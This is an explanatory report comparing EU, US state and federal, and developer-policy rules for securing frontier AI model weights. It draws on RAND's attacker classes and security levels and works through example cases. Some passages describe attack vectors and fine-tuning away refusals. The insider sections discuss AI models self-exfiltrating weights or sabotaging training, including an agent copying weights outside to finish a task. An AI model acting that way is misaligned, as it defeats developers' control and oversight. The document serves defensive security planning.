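# Security requirements for frontier AI models: the EU, the United States and developers' own frameworks compared

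## Model weights, the threat of theft, and the four sets of rules

A frontier AI model is one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. Companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI train these models with a program that works through an enormous body of text and other data and adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the outputs become useful. *California SB 53* (2025), AGORA's database copy of the state's frontier AI law, defines a weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how a model turns inputs into outputs. European officials call weights "parameters".

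Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can run it without the company that made it. Four sets of rules now address the risk of theft: the European Union's AI Act and its code of practice, US state laws, US federal guidance and contract terms, and developers' own published safety policies. A large developer may have to satisfy all four with a single security programme.

### What a thief gains

Training is the expensive part of making a model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A developer also needs data and skilled researchers. Someone who steals the finished weights skips all of this. The thief still needs computing power to run the model, but RAND put the cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words) at 2024 prices. The thief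 also needs the model's architecture (its structure before training), but may be able to infer it from the weights.

Most of a developer's safeguards don't apply to a stolen copy of its model. A company that serves a model from its own computers can filter dangerous questions, keep logs, close accounts or withdraw the model, but it can do none of this when a copy runs on someone else's machines. Developers also train models to refuse certain requests. A stolen copy retains the effect of that training, but the new holder can fine-tune the model (train it a little further on chosen examples) until it stops refusing. The developer also cannot recall the copy. RAND counted at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, and arguably two, citing press reports on a Meta language model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. Guarding a developer's own copies achieves nothing if it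 publishes the weights on purpose, and RAND left such models out of its study.

### Theft, access and distillation

People can misuse a model without holding its weights. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary on security at AI companies, describes a reported breach at Anthropic in April of that year. An unauthorised group used access that the company had given to a contractor to reach Claude Mythos Preview, a model on limited release. The group could send requests to the model but, as far as the account shows, did not take the weights. Anthropic could therefore cut off this unauthorised access afterwards, which it could not have done if the weights had been stolen.

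In distillation, a rival collects a model's answers, often through an ordinary paid account, and trains its own model on them. The rival has to pay for that training, and the resulting imitation may be weaker than the original. RAND still counts distillation as an attack, because its study covers mimicking weights as well as copying them. It also counts model extraction, in which an attacker works out some or all of the weights from the model's responses. Securing the storage system does little against either attack. The useful defences are at the interface, such as a cap on how many requests one set of credentials can make. Distillation has also been the subject of a separate federal warning.

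The EU code distinguishes between some of these harms. In the copy published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group, its security commitment covers risks from "unauthorised releases, unauthorised access, and/or model theft". California's law instead refers to unauthorised "modification or transfer" of weights, which includes tampering, where an intruder alters a model without stealing it. RAND put tampering outside its scope, so a developer cannot use the RAND scale alone to judge how well it has met that part of the California law.

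### RAND's attackers and security levels

Calling a model secure means little without saying which attackers it is secure against. RAND's 2024 report supplied a common way to specify this, based largely on interviews with 32 experts: twelve from national security agencies and the security industry, fourteen senior staff at frontier AI companies, four independent AI specialists with experience at such companies, and two specialists in insider threats. The researchers also searched the literature for past attacks.

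From this they compiled 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting at the weights. A vector went on the list if the team found evidence that someone had used it successfully, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that remain secret. The 38 fall into nine categories:

- running unauthorised code, for example through a software flaw that the vendor does not yet know about
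- compromising existing credentials
- undermining the access control system
- bypassing that system, for example by finding a second, less protected copy of the weights
- AI-specific attacks, including extraction and distillation
- nontrivial access to data or networks, such as wiretaps or reading a device's stray emissions
- unauthorised physical access, from a planted USB device to a military takeover
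- supply chain attacks
- human intelligence, such as bribery, extortion or placing a candidate in a job

Only five of the 38 attack vectors are specific to AI. The rest would be more or less familiar to a bank or a defence contractor. RAND warns that strength against one category of attack does not make up for weakness against another. For example, a well-encrypted server is no help if an administrator takes a bribe.

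The researchers then sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity" (OC1 to OC5) and defined a matching security level for each (SL1 to SL5). The table condenses the definitions as reprinted in a later RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026).

| Attacker class | People and time | Budget, up to | Starting position | Matching level |
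|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access | SL1 likely stops them |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One broadly capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure, no access | SL2 likely stops most |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an insider with far fewer resources | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure without access; or an insider's existing access | SL3 likely stops them |
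| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, a year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state help, such as intercepted communications | SL4 likely stops most |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | SL5 could plausibly claim to stop most |

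The budget grows a hundredfold between OC2 and OC3 and again between OC4 and OC5. The most capable states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers only the handful of operations they care about most. A developer that stops at SL3 is therefore vulnerable to OC4 operations, which leading intelligence services carry out routinely.

The experts scored each vector from 1 to 5 for each class of attacker to decide which defences belong at which level. The score represented the chance that a single operation would succeed against an average technology company with only basic protection, so the risk from many attempts by the same class would be higher. A defence first appears at the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 on the vector it blocks. The experts judged eight vectors likely infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5, and a company that has planned only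 for criminals may not have considered them.

Each level includes the requirements of the levels below it. SL2 is mostly good industry practice applied everywhere, and it doesn't address insider threats. SL3 does, and it calls for two independent layers of security. SL4 calls for four layers, with hardware rather than software enforcing the most critical protections. SL5 calls for eight layers, with the weights kept on a completely isolated network except when in production use. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably take help from the national security community.

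The scale is more trustworthy for SL1 and SL2, on which the experts largely agreed, than for the top two levels, on which they disagreed fundamentally. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The published scores are a rough centre of opinion, not a calculated average. RAND also said that its benchmarks are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and that they do not settle which level a given model needs. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, which gives a commentator's estimate from public documents rather than an audit, puts frontier companies at roughly SL3 in 2026, with a few SL4 measures in place at Anthropic.

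A model that copies its own weights out of the developer's control (self-exfiltration) does not fit neatly into RAND's attacker classes, which are defined by the people, time and money available to the attacker. *Closing the AI Security Gap* treats such a model as an insider threat. That would put it in OC3, a class RAND illustrated with disgruntled employees, but the comparison becomes less apt as models become better at hacking than most employees.

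### The extension to algorithmic insights

Besides model weights, AI companies have algorithmic insights worth stealing. These are the techniques and design know-how that make models better or cheaper to train, and the 2026 RAND report discusses them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months.

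A thief who steals weights has a working model straight away. A stolen insight doesn't come with a model, but it can improve every model the thief trains from then on, provided the thief has the computers, data and engineers to use it. Insights are also much harder to guard. A company can keep terabytes of weights on a few servers and monitor what leaves them, but a good idea may be short enough for someone to pass on in conversation.

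Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept the five attacker classes and the nine categories, consulted 20 experts, and identified 44 attack vectors, six of them specific to insights. Those six include risks from former employees, "elicitation" (drawing information out of someone in conversation) and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. The experts worried most about human intelligence (spying that works through people). They also rated several vectors, such as exposed passwords and misconfigured systems, as feasible even for amateurs. The resulting insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, build on the weight levels and rely mainly on compartmentalisation, which means splitting up knowledge so that few people hold all of it. A company may aim for different levels, such as SL4 for its weights and ISL2 for its insights. California's security clause mentions only weights, so a developer could satisfy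 it in full without saying anything about its research secrets.

### From the 2023 commitments to four sets of rules

The rules on weights all go back to a short document from July 2023, in which seven companies made eight promises to the Biden administration. EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) lists the companies as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The third promise, in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), was to protect "proprietary and unreleased model weights". The companies agreed to limit access to staff whose jobs required it, to run a robust programme for detecting insider threats, and to store and use the weights in a suitably secure environment. Eight more companies joined that September, and the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments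 from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described weights as the most essential part of an AI system.

GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* notes that Paul Nakasone, then head of the National Security Agency, and Nathaniel Fick, the US cyberspace ambassador, had already warned that adversaries such as China might try to steal leading companies' models. The promise, however, named no attacker. Its standard for insider threats was the protection a company gives its most valuable trade secrets. This is a commercial standard, and a company may reasonably spend less on guarding a trade secret than the public would want it to spend on guarding a dangerous model. A year later, RAND's scale provided a standard that did not depend on what the secret was worth to its owner.

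The companies meant the commitments to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force. What followed came from several directions.

**Developer safety frameworks** came first. In these policies, companies promise stronger safeguards for models that reach set levels of dangerous ability, called capability thresholds. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by an independent evaluator of AI models, dates the first to September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish one. By December 2025 twelve had done so, and eleven of those policies covered the security of weights.

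**The EU's legal duty** comes from Article 55(1) of the AI Act, which requires providers of models with systemic risk, currently those trained with more than 10^25 operations, to ensure the models' cyber and physical security (CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, 2025). The Act doesn't specify how to do this, but the code of practice of July 2025 does. Providers who sign the code can show compliance by following it, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Each signatory states a Security Goal, which sets out the attackers its security is meant to stop. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists "unreleased model parameters" among the things the code's measures protect, and insider threats among those they protect against.

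**Federal guidance and contract terms** reach developers through the national security agencies and government purchasing, and the contract terms bind the companies that sign them. The National Security Agency, for example, designates certain models as covered frontier models after a classified test of their cyber capabilities.

**State laws** turn the developer's own policy into a legal obligation. Under SB 53, which California enacted in September 2025, a large frontier developer must write, publish and comply with a framework that describes, among other things, how it secures unreleased weights against insiders and outsiders. Legislators noted in the preamble that the major developers already published such frameworks voluntarily, but complained that the reporting was too inconsistent to protect the public. The law sets no minimum level of security, so each developer chooses the level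 it must meet.

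## Working out which rules bind a developer

Four facts mostly determine which weight-security laws apply to a developer: how much computing power it used in training, how much revenue it has, whether it offers the model in the EU, and whether it has published the weights. Compute is the first to check, because normally none of the statutes apply to a model below the compute thresholds. A developer's own safety policy and any federal contract it has signed are separate commitments that apply regardless of these four facts.

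### Training compute

The EU's threshold for systemic-risk models is 10^25 operations (single arithmetic steps, such as a multiplication). California set its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26, and New York and Illinois adopted the same figure. Only the EU's rules cover models between the two thresholds. According to *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, only a handful of models exceed the state threshold today, but analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

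The AI Act defines systemic risk by capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and crossing the compute threshold only creates a presumption that a model has them. A provider whose model used 1.2×10^25 operations can therefore try to persuade the Commission that the model isn't that capable. California uses the compute threshold itself as the definition, so a developer at 1.2×10^26 can't make that argument.

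Under *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), the computing total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material changes. A developer can therefore cross the threshold months after release by training the model further. A company that downloads someone else's model and fine-tunes it probably doesn't become a frontier developer, since the definition depends on the computing power that the person itself "has used, or intends to use". Because intended computing power also counts, a developer can come under the law when it starts a large training run, before the model is finished.

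The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) also applies before a model goes on the market. It commits signatories to protecting the model "along the entire model lifecycle", which includes development. A signatory must settle its overall risk framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that it has a systemic-risk model, and at least two weeks before launch.

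California's threshold may change. The state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and recommend updates to the legislature.

### Revenue

The EU's security duty does not depend on a developer's revenue. Smaller companies may put less detail in their Model Reports, but the code's security commitment makes no exception for them.

In the three states, only a "large frontier developer" has to publish a framework that covers model weights. This is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies under common control, so a small laboratory inside a large group counts as large. A company whose revenue for the year passes $500 million in the autumn becomes a large frontier developer on 1 January.

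New York originally defined large developers by compute. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that a 2026 amendment replaced that test with California's revenue figure. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes the definitions in California, New York and Illinois as now "materially identical". A developer that has worked out its status in California can therefore apply the same answer in the other two states.

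### Where the developer offers the model

The AI Act applies to any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, whether or not the provider has a presence in Europe. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the amendments of July 2026 kept this rule. A company in San Francisco that sells customers in Paris access to its general-purpose model is therefore a provider under the Act.

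New York's law covers frontier models developed, deployed or operated wholly or partly in the state. It exempts accredited New York colleges and universities doing academic research, as well as Empire AI, a research consortium. Illinois's registration rule uses similar wording, while California's statute has no clause on geography. Lawyers at Crowell & Moring read all three laws as covering any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, which would include practically every major developer in the world. The New York and Illinois texts support that reading fairly directly, but for California it rests on the absence of any geographic limit.

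New York and Illinois will also require each large developer to file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. The statement gives the company's names, offices, principal owners and contacts. Developers must also pay a share of the cost of running the scheme, and those operating without a statement face a penalty of $1,000 a day. Both requirements begin on 1 January 2027, so a company that is unsure of its status must decide by then whether it is a large developer.

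### Published and unreleased weights

The EU code limits the duty to protect model weights in two ways. Signatories must protect a model only until they securely delete its parameters or those parameters become publicly available for download. A model is also exempt from the whole security commitment if its capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model that anyone can download, presumably because a thief gains little by stealing a model when a better one is free.

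The exemption is hard to apply because the commitment doesn't explain how to compare capabilities, and a model may be worse than a downloadable rival at programming but better at biology. Elsewhere in the code, Samwald and colleagues count one model as "similarly safe or safer" than another only if the first scores no higher than the second on any relevant benchmark. That test has a different purpose, but a cautious developer could adapt it by claiming the exemption only if the downloadable model is ahead on every capability relevant to systemic risk.

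The code's glossary adds that such comparisons are between single versions of models. The version a developer sells may therefore qualify for the exemption while a stronger version in its research department does not. As downloadable models improve, a model that needed full protection at launch may also no longer fall under the commitment a year later.

The AI Act's security duty has no equivalent to this exemption from the code. A provider that relies on the exemption therefore assumes that the AI Office will regard little or no protection as "adequate" for an outclassed model. That assumption seems reasonable, given that the Commission has endorsed the code, but the AI Office could disagree.

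The protection ends when the parameters become publicly available, but the text doesn't specify who has to publish them. Read literally, this means a thief who posts stolen weights online would end the developer's commitment. That would make some sense for secrecy, since nothing would remain to hide, but less for tampering, because the developer would still be running its own copy for customers. The code's commitments are meant to be interpreted in light of their purpose, so the AI Office could reject the literal reading.

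California requires a developer's framework to cover the security of "unreleased" model weights, but the statute doesn't define "unreleased". When customers can use a model through a website but can't download it, the developer has deployed the model, yet its weights are still unreleased in the ordinary sense of the word. The statute's wording supports this reading, since it defines "deploy" separately and uses a different term for weights. If deployment counted as release, the duty would end when the product launched and wouldn't cover a company's most valuable models.

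Unlike the EU, the states do not compare a developer's model with downloadable ones, so a large frontier developer must describe how it secures its secret weights even if anyone can download a stronger model for free.

### The EU duty and the code

Article 55(1)(d) sets out the EU's security duty, which requires providers to ensure an "adequate" level of protection. A provider with badly guarded servers is in breach even if its written policy is excellent.

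The Act doesn't define "adequate". The code partly clarifies the word by requiring protection strong enough to keep systemic risks acceptable. The provider sets the criteria for acceptable risk but must justify them to the AI Office. The provider then writes its Security Goal and picks controls to match.

Following the code is voluntary. The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the code is an adequate tool for demonstrating compliance. The Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than they would get by proving compliance another way. But Samwald and colleagues state at the outset that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". The AI Office could in principle find that a signatory had followed the code and still failed to protect its model adequately.

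The code is also a stopgap that providers may rely on until there is a harmonised standard, a technical standard written by European standards bodies and published in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that complies with a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirement, which is a stronger legal assurance than the code offers. Such a standard may take some time to arrive. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, cites the slow preparation of standards as one reason for easing another part of the Act, the rules on high-risk AI systems.

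In September 2026, the Commission listed 21 companies as signatories to the whole code. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, as well as many smaller firms that probably have no systemic-risk model, so a signature does not show that the security chapter applies to a company. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which covers model weights, and must meet the Act's transparency and copyright requirements by other means.

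Meta is notably absent from the Commission's later list of signatories to the AI Code, as are the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba. Meta had already announced that it would not sign by the time the first names came out, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). The Commission doesn't explain why its list has fewer than the roughly 26 companies in that headline.

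Refusing to sign the code of practice does not remove the duty. If Meta places a systemic-risk model on the EU market, Article 55(1)(d) binds it just as it binds Google, which signed. Meta has to devise its own evidence to persuade the AI Office that it complies, and officials will very likely compare that evidence with the code.

### The state laws: a promise the developer must keep

California regulates a developer's conduct less directly, by requiring a framework that describes how the developer "approaches" ten topics, including the security of unreleased weights.

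Because each developer chooses the level it must meet, the law can penalize a company with better security than its rival. Suppose one company promises security at RAND's SL4 and achieves SL3, while a rival promises SL2 and achieves it. California can fine the first company but not the rival. This gives developers a reason to keep their promises modest or vague. But the state can also fine a large developer that fails to publish a compliant document or makes materially misleading statements about its compliance. A framework that ignored weights would clearly break the law, though one that covered them in two bland sentences might not. A developer may also lower its standard later if it publishes the change with a justification.

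The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same structure as California's law but slightly stricter wording. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the governor signed the original law on 19 December 2025 and the amended version on 27 March 2026. A large developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" the ten topics, so two generic sentences would be harder to defend than in California. The clause on weights is the same in both laws.

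Neither New York's RAISE Act nor Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) sets a minimum level of security. Both require the developer to implement its framework and comply with it, so a description alone is not enough. SB 315 uses California's softer verb, "approaches", and omits New York's requirement for detail.

New York could tighten its rules without a new statute. The law creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services that may make regulations to implement the existing provisions and may consider further requirements for reporting or publication. This would probably let the office specify how much detail a framework must contain. It probably would not let the office impose a minimum set of controls, since the additional powers all concern information.

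New York's law starts on 1 January 2027. People often give the same date for Illinois, but there it applies only to the disclosure statement. The Illinois duty to write and follow a framework, including the part on weights, begins on 1 January 2028, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms. Annual independent audits begin on the same day.

Federal action could displace parts of these state laws. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body, or where federal law pre-empts it. All three states also let a developer comply by meeting an equivalent federal rule that the state has designated. This option covers only incident reporting in California and New York, but in Illinois it can satisfy the entire Act, so a suitable federal law might also replace the Illinois duty on weights.

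### Enforcers, fines and dates

The EU's duties for providers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but nobody could enforce them for the first year. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a guide to the Act, models released before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Until then, an older model still on sale may therefore lawfully fall short of duties that its successor must already meet.

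The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can request documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation, order a provider to correct problems and impose fines, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* adds that the Office can commission independent evaluations with access to source code. People who work with model providers can also report possible violations, which may include weak security, through a secure channel described in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

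The omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, did not change the duty to secure model weights. It postponed the rules on high-risk AI systems by 12 or 16 months, depending on the type of system, but rolled back nothing already in force, according to the legal guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The Commission already had exclusive competence over general-purpose models, so developers answer to it on weight security rather than to 27 national authorities. The omnibus gives the Commission's AI Office similar control over most AI systems built on a model from the same corporate group. Previously, the same provider had to have made both the model and the system. A group whose subsidiary runs a chatbot on the parent's model will now usually deal with the AI Office about both.

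The omnibus confirms that a high-risk AI system which meets the essential requirements of the EU's separate law on the cybersecurity of digital products can also count as meeting Article 15, the AI Act's cybersecurity rule for such systems. A declaration of conformity for a product doesn't fulfil the Article 55 duty to protect a systemic-risk model's weights, though a security team could misread the provision that way.

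The table sets out the dates and penalties for the duty on weights.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Over 10^25 operations (a presumption) | Over 10^26 | Over 10^26 | Over 10^26 |
| Revenue, with affiliates | No test | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | Over $500 million |
| Duty on weights | Protect them adequately | Publish a framework and comply with it | The same, described "in detail" | The same as California |
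| Duty starts | 2 August 2025 (2027 for older models) | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Enforcer | AI Office | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |
| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |

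The EU's percentage exceeds its fixed sum once turnover passes €500 million. Above that level, the maximum fine grows with the company's turnover, while the states' maximums stay fixed. New York originally planned fines of $10 million and $30 million, but its 2026 amendment cut them to $1 million and $3 million. The total a developer could owe under state law depends partly on how courts count violations, and SB 53 doesn't define "violation". A company that fails to meet a security promise for a year might have committed one violation or many.

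### Four cases

In each of these cases the developer offers a new model in the EU and in all three states.

The first example is a company with $200 million in revenue that trains a model with 5×10^25 operations and keeps the weights secret. The model is above the EU's compute threshold but below the states', so Article 55(1)(d) imposes the only statutory duty to secure its weights. The company's revenue doesn't affect that duty, but it does affect the maximum fine. Three per cent of turnover would be about $6 million, so the higher figure of €15 million applies, which is a large sum for a company of this size. Before spending much on controls, the company should check the code's exemption for models weaker than those already free to download, because a model trained with far less compute than the largest ones has a fair chance of qualifying. If the company stays out of the EU market, none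 of the four laws requires it to secure the weights.

A developer with $2 billion in revenue and a model trained with 3×10^26 operations is covered by the laws of the EU, California, New York and Illinois. EU law requires it to protect the model's weights adequately, with a maximum fine of about $60 million. California already requires it to publish a framework and follow it. New York's requirement takes effect on 1 January 2027 and Illinois's a year later. The three states' lists of topics are almost word for word the same, so one framework can serve all three, and it is sensible to write it to New York's standard of detail. But if the developer tells the EU's AI Office that it defends against a certain class of attacker, and its American framework promises something different, each enforcer may ask it to explain the difference.

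If the developer of a model trained with 3×10^26 operations has only $200 million in revenue, it is a frontier developer but not a large one, so the state duty to secure weights doesn't apply, even though the model may be just as dangerous if stolen. In California, the company must still publish basic facts about each new model, report critical safety incidents, protect whistleblowers and avoid materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. These obligations are weaker than they appear, because the civil penalty clauses in all three states cover only large frontier developers. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue in California, but the Attorney General can't use SB 53 to fine the company over a missing report. California's legislature acknowledged in its findings that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that further legislation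 may then be necessary.

For a company like this, the only statutory security requirement comes from the EU, with the same €15 million ceiling as for the smaller model. That could change quickly if a group with enough revenue buys control of the company, because the company would then become a large frontier developer through its new affiliates.

The last developer has $2 billion in revenue, trains a model with 3×10^26 operations and publishes the weights. Until it publishes them, it has the same obligations as any other large developer. The frameworks it writes under state law must cover the unreleased weights, and the EU code requires it to protect them unless a more capable model is already available for download. Someone who steals the weights a month before release gets them before the developer has finished its safety tests, and perhaps before it has decided to publish.

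Once a version's weights are public, the code's security commitment and the state clauses on unreleased weights no longer apply to that version. Both still apply to the developer's other models with unreleased weights. They also apply to a more capable version of the same model if its weights are unreleased, because the code's exemption compares versions one at a time.

A developer also cannot escape the EU's rules by publishing a model to avoid having to secure it. Under the code, a signatory may make a model available only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable, and its safety measures must take the method of release into account. Samwald and colleagues list initially withholding the parameters as one such measure. If a model is too dangerous to store on a poorly protected server, a signatory would have difficulty concluding that the risks of offering it as a free download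 are acceptable.

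## Choosing the attacker to defend against under the EU code

Measure 6.1 of the EU code requires a signatory's Security Goal to specify the "threat actors" its security should stop, and Measure 6.2 requires security measures that meet the goal. A company that names only criminals therefore needs only enough protection to keep criminals out.

The code limits the provider's choice, though. Measure 6.1 lists "non-state external threats", "insider threats" and "other expected threat actors" after the word "including", and under the code's glossary the items after that word are a minimum. Every signatory must therefore cover non-state outsiders and insiders, and work out who else is likely to attack.

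When choosing which attackers to defend against, a developer must consider what its models can do now and what it expects them to do later. A more capable model is more valuable to steal, and a model that is good at hacking may also help an attacker or become an attacker itself.

### The outside attacker

The glossary's definition of a non-state external threat closely follows OC3, the RAND attacker class that SL3 is meant to stop.

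| | EU code: non-state external threat | RAND: OC3 |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Non-state actors only | Anyone with these resources; cybercrime syndicates and insiders are the typical cases |
| People | "Roughly comparable" to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals | Ten experienced professionals |
| Time | Several months | Several months |
| Budget for the operation | Up to €1 million | Up to $1 million |
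| Attack infrastructure | Major, already in place | Major, already in place |
| Access at the start | None | None for outsiders |
| Insiders | Defined separately, with no limit on resources | In the same class, with far fewer resources than the outside team |

The drafters almost certainly took the definition from RAND, and the change of currency makes little practical difference. The restriction to non-state actors matters more, because RAND sorts operations by their resources, so a small, cheap operation by an intelligence service can fall within OC3. Under the code, the same operation isn't a non-state external threat.

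The code also defines no higher level of attacker. RAND describes its classes as thresholds along a continuum, so a company worried about a gang of 20 people with €3 million can see that the gang is stronger than OC3 but well short of OC4. The gang also exceeds the code's definition, but the only category in the code that could cover it is "other expected threat actors".

RAND and the code also differ on how reliable the defence must be. RAND expects a company at SL3 to be likely to stop an OC3 attack. The code requires measures that "meet" the Security Goal but sets no required probability of success, so a careful provider will state in its goal how confident it intends to be of stopping an attack.

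### Insiders, including the model itself

The code's definition of an insider threat covers both accidental leaks and hostile operations by anyone with access to sensitive resources. Its examples include senior management, senior researchers, disgruntled employees and industrial spies who have infiltrated the company. A security plan that trusts the chief executive by default therefore doesn't fit the definition.

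The definition does not limit insiders to non-state actors, so an agent placed in a research team by a foreign intelligence service is an insider under the code. Every signatory must therefore plan for at least one form of state attack, even if its Security Goal does not mention states.

The definition covers AI models and AI systems as well as humans, with self-exfiltration as an example. The appendix on controls also requires protection against models that copy weights out or sabotage training. The definition isn't restricted to the model whose weights are at risk, so it also covers a coding agent that can reach the storage system for a different model.

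The meaning of "hostile" is less clear for a model. An agent might copy a file of weights to an outside server, without any hostile aim, because that seems to be the quickest way to finish its task. But the glossary defines self-exfiltration as access to or transfer of weights from secure storage by the model itself, with no mention of motive, and the insider definition also covers accidental leakage. A provider would therefore be unwise to exclude such a case just because the model had no hostile aim.

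AI insiders also require different planning from human insiders, because a provider can't run a background check on a model as it can on an engineer, and one model may run as thousands of copies with the same permissions. The code leaves it to the provider to decide how capable an AI insider to assume. The sensible starting point is the strongest model the provider runs internally, which may be stronger than anything it sells.

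### From SL3 to a definition in words

The third draft of the code, from March 2025, appears to have named SL3 as its minimum. The best evidence is METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, a sample policy for an imaginary developer, based mainly on that draft's safety and security section. The policy commits the developer to security that meets "at least RAND SL3 security goals", with higher requirements for models that pose greater risks. METR also drew on companies' existing policies, so the sample doesn't prove the draft's exact wording, but the SL3 minimum very probably came from the draft.

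The sample shows how a developer might have applied such a rule. The imaginary company must reach SL3 before it develops a model that could carry out state-grade cyberattacks by itself, or one that could guide non-experts towards chemical or biological weapons. For a model that could automate much of AI research, the requirement rises to "SL4+". In one of the scenarios behind that higher requirement, a top state attacker steals the model and uses it to speed up its own AI research. METR warned that measures at this level did not yet exist.

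The final text of July 2025 replaced SL3 in the Security Goal with the glossary's two attacker definitions and the open category of other expected attackers. RAND's report now appears only in the documentation rules, as an example of guidance. Those rules require a signatory to explain how its measures meet the goal, including how far they align with international standards or other guidance. A company may still cite SL3 as evidence, but the commitment isn't automatically fulfilled by reaching SL3 or broken by missing one of RAND's recommended controls.

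The drafters' principles may explain the change. In the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and their colleagues aimed for specific measures that avoid unnecessary proxy terms or metrics. A security level can become such a proxy if a company works through the list of controls for SL3 without checking whether ten professionals could still get in. But the principles also favoured references to outside sources that can change with the technology, which would have been a reason to keep the RAND scale. The principles don't discuss SL3, so this explanation is a guess.

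The change had little effect for outside criminals, since the attacker is nearly the same. It had more effect at the top of the scale, where a rule requiring SL4 for certain models would have made providers prepare for the routine operations of leading intelligence services. The final text instead leaves providers to decide which other attackers they expect.

### Whether leading providers must plan for states

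Measure 6.1 does not name states as attackers to defend against. A company such as Google or OpenAI must plan for agents that a foreign intelligence service might place inside it. Whether it must also plan for other attacks by such a service depends on how one reads "other expected threat actors".

There is a good textual case that a leading developer must include states. The outside attackers the code names are explicitly non-state, so states are the most obvious outsiders left for the word "other" to cover. Developers also have good reason to expect attacks from states. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes closed models as attractive targets for everyone from amateur hackers to nation-states. If the most capable states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, as RAND estimated, a leading developer that leaves them out is assuming that it isn't among any such state's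 top hundred or so targets.

The purpose of the commitment also supports defending against states, since the duty to keep systemic risks acceptable covers theft by anyone. A provider that ignores states therefore has to argue either that no state is likely to try to steal its model, or that the risk would be acceptable if one succeeded. The second argument would be awkward for a company that describes its own model as dangerous in the wrong hands.

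On the narrower reading, the provider decides which attackers it expects and may leave out states. The drafters clearly had the distinction between state and non-state attackers in mind, and could have added "state actors" to the list if they had wanted every leading provider to cover them. The documentation rules require a provider to describe its Security Goal and explain how its measures meet it, but no clause specifically requires it to justify its choice of attackers.

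Feasibility also supports the narrower reading. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, calls securing weights against top-tier adversaries one of the hardest problems in AI security. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that some critical measures, such as securing hardware supply chains and facilities, would probably take years, and finds that some developers commit to securing weights against cybercrime syndicates and insiders while others have made no public security commitments. If the code required full protection against states from the start, much of the industry would have been in breach as soon as it signed.

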